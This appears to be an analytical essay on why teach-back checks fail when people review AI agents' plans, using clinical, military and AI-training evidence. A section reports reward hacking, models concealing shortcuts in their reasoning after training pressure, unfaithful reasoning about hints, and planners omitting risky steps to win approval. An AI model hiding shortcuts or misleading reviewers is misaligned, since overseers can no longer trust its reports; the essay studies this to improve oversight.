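A shop manager can understand every word of a refund plan, describe it perfectly, and still approve the wrong refunds. She may be unable to act on the plan, forget it before she needs it, not know what to do when circumstances change, or privately think it is a bad idea. The explanation she was given may also be wrong. Clinics have similar problems. In White's study, heart failure patients who passed the teach-back returned to hospital about as often as those who failed it.

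### Saying it and doing it

Davis and colleagues (2006) compared how well patients could describe a dose with how well they could count it out. They showed five labelled prescription bottles to 395 patients at three clinics serving poor communities and asked how they would take each medicine. Doctors marked 374 of the 1,975 answers (19%) as wrong, mostly because patients got the dose or frequency wrong. One label read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". Patients who stated that instruction correctly then had to count out the tablets for one day. The correct count was four.

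MDedge's *literacy affects drug label reading* reports that 84% of patients stated the instruction correctly and 80% of those with adequate literacy counted out the right number of tablets. Among patients who read at or below a sixth-grade level, 70.7% stated the instruction correctly but only 34.7% could show how many tablets to take in a day, according to Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*.

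About half of the low-literacy patients who stated the instruction correctly couldn't count out the tablets if that 34.7% is a share of all low-literacy patients, or nearly two-thirds if it is a share of only those who stated it correctly. *Health Literacy and Prescribing*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, suggests that the word "twice" causes the most trouble. Patients who don't register it as a separate instruction would presumably count out two tablets and stop.

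The experiment probably makes teach-back look worse than it is. Patients had the label in front of them, so some may have read it out, which is closer to a read-back. A nurse who insisted on the patient's own words might have heard "two with breakfast and two with dinner", which is much better evidence of understanding. Patients also had to work out a day's supply, a small sum they don't need to do at home if they take two tablets each time. AHRQ PSNet's *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (2011) notes that the researchers didn't directly test whether misunderstandings led to medication errors. Still, some of these patients would probably have taken half their dose, and a listener would have had no reason to correct them.

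The remedy is a show-back, in which the patient demonstrates what to do. For a patient on a blood thinner, AHRQ suggests that the clinician say that many people have trouble remembering how to take it, then hand over the pills and ask the patient to show how they will take them.

A reviewer may have to act while the agent is working, and she can restate the plan perfectly without knowing whether she can do her part or what will happen if she does. The hospital's database manager, for example, says that she will stop the agent if it phones to report a difference between the old and new databases. If a colleague started a practice run on a test copy and asked her to stop it, she might discover that her account doesn't have permission, or that stopping it halfway leaves the wards locked out of both databases.

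### Remembering it later

Voelliger and colleagues (2021) taught people to check their pulse for atrial fibrillation. Nearly all of them could name a symptom in a teach-back straight after the lesson, but three weeks later more than half couldn't name any. Most of those who forgot must therefore have passed the teach-back.

The study had about 80 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have forgotten more without teach-back. Other heart patients seem to have remembered more. Rosa and colleagues describe two studies of heart failure patients in which patients' knowledge was still better after three months than it had been before. One of these, by Awoke and colleagues, used a standard questionnaire, and answering one is easier than naming a symptom unaided. Some of Voelliger's participants might also have recognized a symptom on a list, or when they felt it.

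The simplest remedy is to check again later, without giving the answer first. Voelliger and colleagues concluded that their participants needed booster sessions. A clinic could phone patients after a week or two to find out which of them need a booster session.

Forgetting matters if a reviewer approves a plan on Wednesday and the agent phones her at three on Sunday morning, but not if she approves it within minutes of reading about it and has nothing more to do. In the first case, the hospital could have her restate the stopping conditions and the deletion on Saturday evening, and keep the agent from starting until she does. A written copy of the plan would also help, but only if she remembers enough to realize she should look something up.

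When a plan runs for months, a reviewer could also forget what would be a reason to stop the agent and still go on approving its weekly reports long afterward. She would be like the participants who kept checking their pulse after forgetting the symptoms.

### When the situation changes

Armies have their own form of teach-back. A commander's order includes the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, which should guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. *I Don't Know What I've Said* (Crissman, 2022) describes the confirmation brief and the backbrief, which the US military uses to check that subordinates have understood.

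In the 1990s, Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods tested how well officers could use a commander's intent once the situation had changed. Four US Army battalion commanders and their staffs received orders to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. They had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent, for the four company commanders in each battalion. The company commanders spent another week writing orders for their companies, then briefed these back to their battalion commander.

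The researchers then wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they had finished their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do, and the company commanders separately said what they would do.

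The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions (53%) matched their intent. But three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. In another three, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but he accepted it because the reasoning seemed roughly right. That leaves 11 genuine matches out of 32 (34%).

With so few decisions, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 20% and 50%. The study also had no comparison group, so these officers might have done even worse without briefing back. A decision that the battalion commander didn't expect also isn't necessarily a bad one. But the study does show that officers can study an order for a week, brief their own plans back to their commander, and still often do something other than what he wanted when something unexpected happens. Some had served under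 him for a week and some for 21 months, and this made no obvious difference.

The company commanders who matched their commander's intent had referred to his statement of it, while the others generally hadn't. Some of the others stuck to their assigned mission even though a nearby event had put the whole operation at risk. Sometimes a company commander and his commander disagreed about the meaning of a military term such as "delay". An officer who repeats that word in a briefing will sound as if he agrees with his commander, and neither may notice that they mean different things by it.

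The remedy is to ask people to predict what should happen under changed conditions. In a training exercise that grew out of this research, the unit's second-in-command writes three to five reports of unexpected events. The commander and each subordinate are filmed separately as they reason aloud about the reports, and then they watch the recordings together. They compare their reasoning as well as their decisions, which can reveal that their decisions matched only by luck.

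The database manager's colleague could ask what the agent will do if the wards find the new database very slow at half past four, which the plan doesn't cover. Suppose she expects the agent to put the wards back on the old database, but the planner is asked separately and answers that it would carry on and delete the old database at five. They have found a gap in the plan while there is still time to fix it. The planner may be wrong about what it would do, so a rehearsal on a copy of the records would be better evidence.

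The analogy with the army is limited because the database manager, unlike a company commander, won't carry out the plan she restates. The agent will, so she is more like the battalion commander in that respect. Even if she understands the plan completely, her restatement can't show whether the agent would do what she wants when the plan fails, so somebody has to put the same questions to the agent.

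### Understanding without agreeing

People can describe a plan accurately without believing in it. For example, a patient may explain exactly how to take a medicine he has already decided not to take. How often this happens in teach-back is unknown.

The wording of the question can make a patient's doubts harder to express. In one of AHRQ's scripts, the clinician asks the patient to "tell me back the plan we've made", which the clinician will then type up. The wording is friendly but implies that the patient agreed to the plan. If he didn't, he has to contradict the clinician to say so, though he was asked only for a summary.

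A correct restatement doesn't show whether a reviewer approved a plan under pressure. Suppose a junior engineer thinks a plan is risky, but the agent's last thirty plans worked, her team is waiting, and her manager has already announced the date. She would have to justify a refusal to her team and manager, but nobody would ask her to justify an approval, so she restates the plan correctly and approves it. If the plan fails, her restatement may even count against her, because the company has a record that she knew what she was approving.

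Asking a reviewer "Do you agree?" is no better than asking "Do you understand?", because yes is the easy answer to both. She can mention a doubt more easily if she is asked what worries her most about the plan, or what she would change if the decision were hers alone. But these questions won't help if she isn't really free to refuse. She needs to be able to postpone a plan without giving a full justification, and to take her objection to someone with no stake in the project's deadline.

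A company could also look at how often its reviewers reject plans. Claude Code's users do so fairly often, but many of them are probably supervising their own work, so rejecting a plan disappoints nobody. If a company's reviewers have approved several hundred plans in a row, the plans might all have been good, but the company should find out whether any reviewer wanted to reject one.

### From the world to the restatement

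A reviewer who can act on an explanation, remembers it and agrees with it may still approve a bad plan, because the explanation may be wrong. The planner forms a plan from its model of the world, a person or system explains the plan, and the reviewer restates the explanation. Information can be lost or distorted at each step.

| Step | How it could fail in the hospital's plan | How to find the failure |
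|---|---|---|
| World to plan | The planner assumes that every drug has a code in the new database, but 40 drugs don't | Search both databases for drugs without a matching code |
| Plan to explanation | The explanation leaves out the deletion at 5 a.m. | List every deletion in the agent's commands |
| Explanation to restatement | The explanation mentions the deletion, but the reviewer doesn't take it in | Teach-back |

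Teach-back by itself tests only the last step. If the explanation contains a false assumption, an accurate restatement will contain it too. The database manager said that every drug had a code in the new system, and her colleague gave her credit because the plan assumed it. Neither of them had checked whether it was true. If the explanation omits the deletion, she will omit it as well. If it misleadingly describes the deletion as "archiving the old database", she will repeat that and pass. An answer key taken from the plan itself covers the middle step too, but it still can't catch the false assumption, because the plan contains the same error.

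Clinicians can usually concentrate on the last step because other people have checked the earlier ones. Researchers have tested the drug in trials, a regulator has approved it, and a pharmacist may have checked for interactions with the patient's other medicines. When a planner writes a new plan for one hospital's databases, possibly nobody has made comparable checks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan has a 90% chance of fitting the facts, that the explanation has a 90% chance of covering everything important in the plan, and that a reviewer who passes has an 83% chance of having understood the explanation. If these are independent, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is

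0.90 × 0.90 × 0.83 ≈ 0.67

Even a perfect teach-back would raise this only to 81%. If the plan had only a 60% chance of fitting the facts, the figure would reach only 54%. A hospital in that position would do better to spend its time checking the plan's assumptions.

Restricting what the agent can do can also limit the damage from a bad explanation. If the reviewer approves a list of permitted actions and the software blocks everything else, an agent that didn't mention deleting the old database won't be able to delete it. This only works if the list is specific, because permission to "manage the old database" would cover deleting it.

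### Explanations that leave things out

An explanation may omit something because the planner judged it unimportant, or it may mislead more systematically. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a good explanation depends on who receives it, as when a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. An AI system therefore needs a model of what the person already believes. They also show how a system could use the same model to hide its goals or lie, since knowing what someone believes makes it easier to predict which false account they will accept.

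This is a particular problem for teach-back because a planner that had learned to seek approval could use the reviewer's restatement to find out which omissions she hadn't noticed. That is another reason to have someone other than the planner listen to the restatement.

A model's account can become less complete even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In *reward hacking*, a model scores well in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as its developers intended. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might write the expected answers into the program. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem.

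According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

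In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests the penalty caused the decline. The model could avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and it evidently learned the second more than the first.

Someone who restated that model's reasoning perfectly at the end of training would have missed more than a third of its shortcuts, though the model still mentioned most of them. The training run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released. The model was also writing notes for itself rather than explaining a plan to a reviewer. But a developer who trained a planner to get its plans approved might produce the same effect. If reviewers reject plans whose explanations mention a risky step, the planner can get more approvals by dropping the step or by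 not mentioning it.

Models also left things out without such an accident. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave models a hint about the answer to a question and checked whether those that used it said so in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now long out of date.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A model that takes fewer shortcuts has fewer to leave out of its explanations. But reviewers who rely on those explanations also need to know what share of the remaining shortcuts the model mentions, and that share can fall even as the number of shortcuts falls.

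### Knowing what a plan is and knowing whether it is good

A reviewer may understand a complete and true explanation of a plan and still be unable to tell whether the plan is good. Someone who has just learned chess can follow a grandmaster's plan to trade queens and attack on the left, and repeat it accurately, but she can't tell whether it will win because that depends on thousands of positions she has never seen.

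A reviewer can restate a plan by drawing mainly on the explanation, but judging the plan requires knowledge that the explanation may not contain. The database manager may know that the agent will delete the old database an hour after the wards switch over. To decide whether that is too soon, she needs to know how long faults usually take to appear after a move like this. If the last two moves went wrong on the third day, an hour is far too short. She also needs to know the alternatives. If keeping the old database for a month would cost almost nothing, there would be no reason to take the risk.

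Plans become harder to judge as AI planners become more capable, because a plan may be good for reasons that a reviewer can repeat but cannot check. Her approval could then add almost nothing to the planner's own opinion, even if her restatement is excellent.

Some remedies don't require her to become an expert. She could ask a second AI system that hasn't seen the plan to propose its own, then look into the differences. If the second plan keeps the old database for a month, she has a reason to ask why the first one doesn't. But the two systems may share a mistaken assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a successful trial run on a copy of the records.

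### Whether restating helps people notice flaws

Supporters of teach-back could reply that a reviewer who restates a plan has to think about it, and may notice a flaw she missed while reading. Anna's mother did this when she realized the lunchtime dose would be a problem at school.

This is plausible for some flaws. If the database manager happens to know that the children's ward records doses in different units, she may stop when she hears herself say that all the doses are in the same units. She may also notice an omission if she gets to the end and wonders what happens to the old database. She is less likely to notice a smooth but false account, because nothing is missing and nothing contradicts what she knows. The same is true of a false assumption about something she has never dealt with.

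There is little direct evidence for the reply. Anna's mother is a character in a training script, not a real case. In experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, people who tried to explain something became less sure that they understood it, but doubting one's own understanding is different from finding a fault in somebody else's plan. In Shattuck and Woods's study, company commanders briefed their plans back, but many of the differences between them and their battalion commanders still came out only when the situation changed.

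Sankaranarayanan's experiment with novice programmers comes closer to testing whether explaining AI-written code helps people notice its faults. Websites built by participants who had to explain the code passed about nine in ten of the tests, and so did websites built by participants who accepted code freely. The experiment therefore gives no sign that explaining improved what people accepted, although it helped them repair the code later. However, the high scores left little room for improvement, and the participants were beginners who might not have recognized a fault.

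Restating a plan could also make a reviewer less critical of it. If saying a plan aloud makes people more committed to it, that would help a patient with a sound prescription but hinder a reviewer, whose job is to find problems with the plan. Asking the reviewer to describe the plan and also give the best reason for refusing it might counteract this.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which they plant a flaw in each of several plans, have one group of reviewers restate the plans and another reread them for the same length of time, and count how many in each group find the flaw. If 30% of those who reread the plan found it and 45% of those who restated the plan did, an experiment with about 160 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The planted flaws should include false assumptions, omissions and misleading descriptions, since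 restating may help reviewers find some kinds of flaw but not others.
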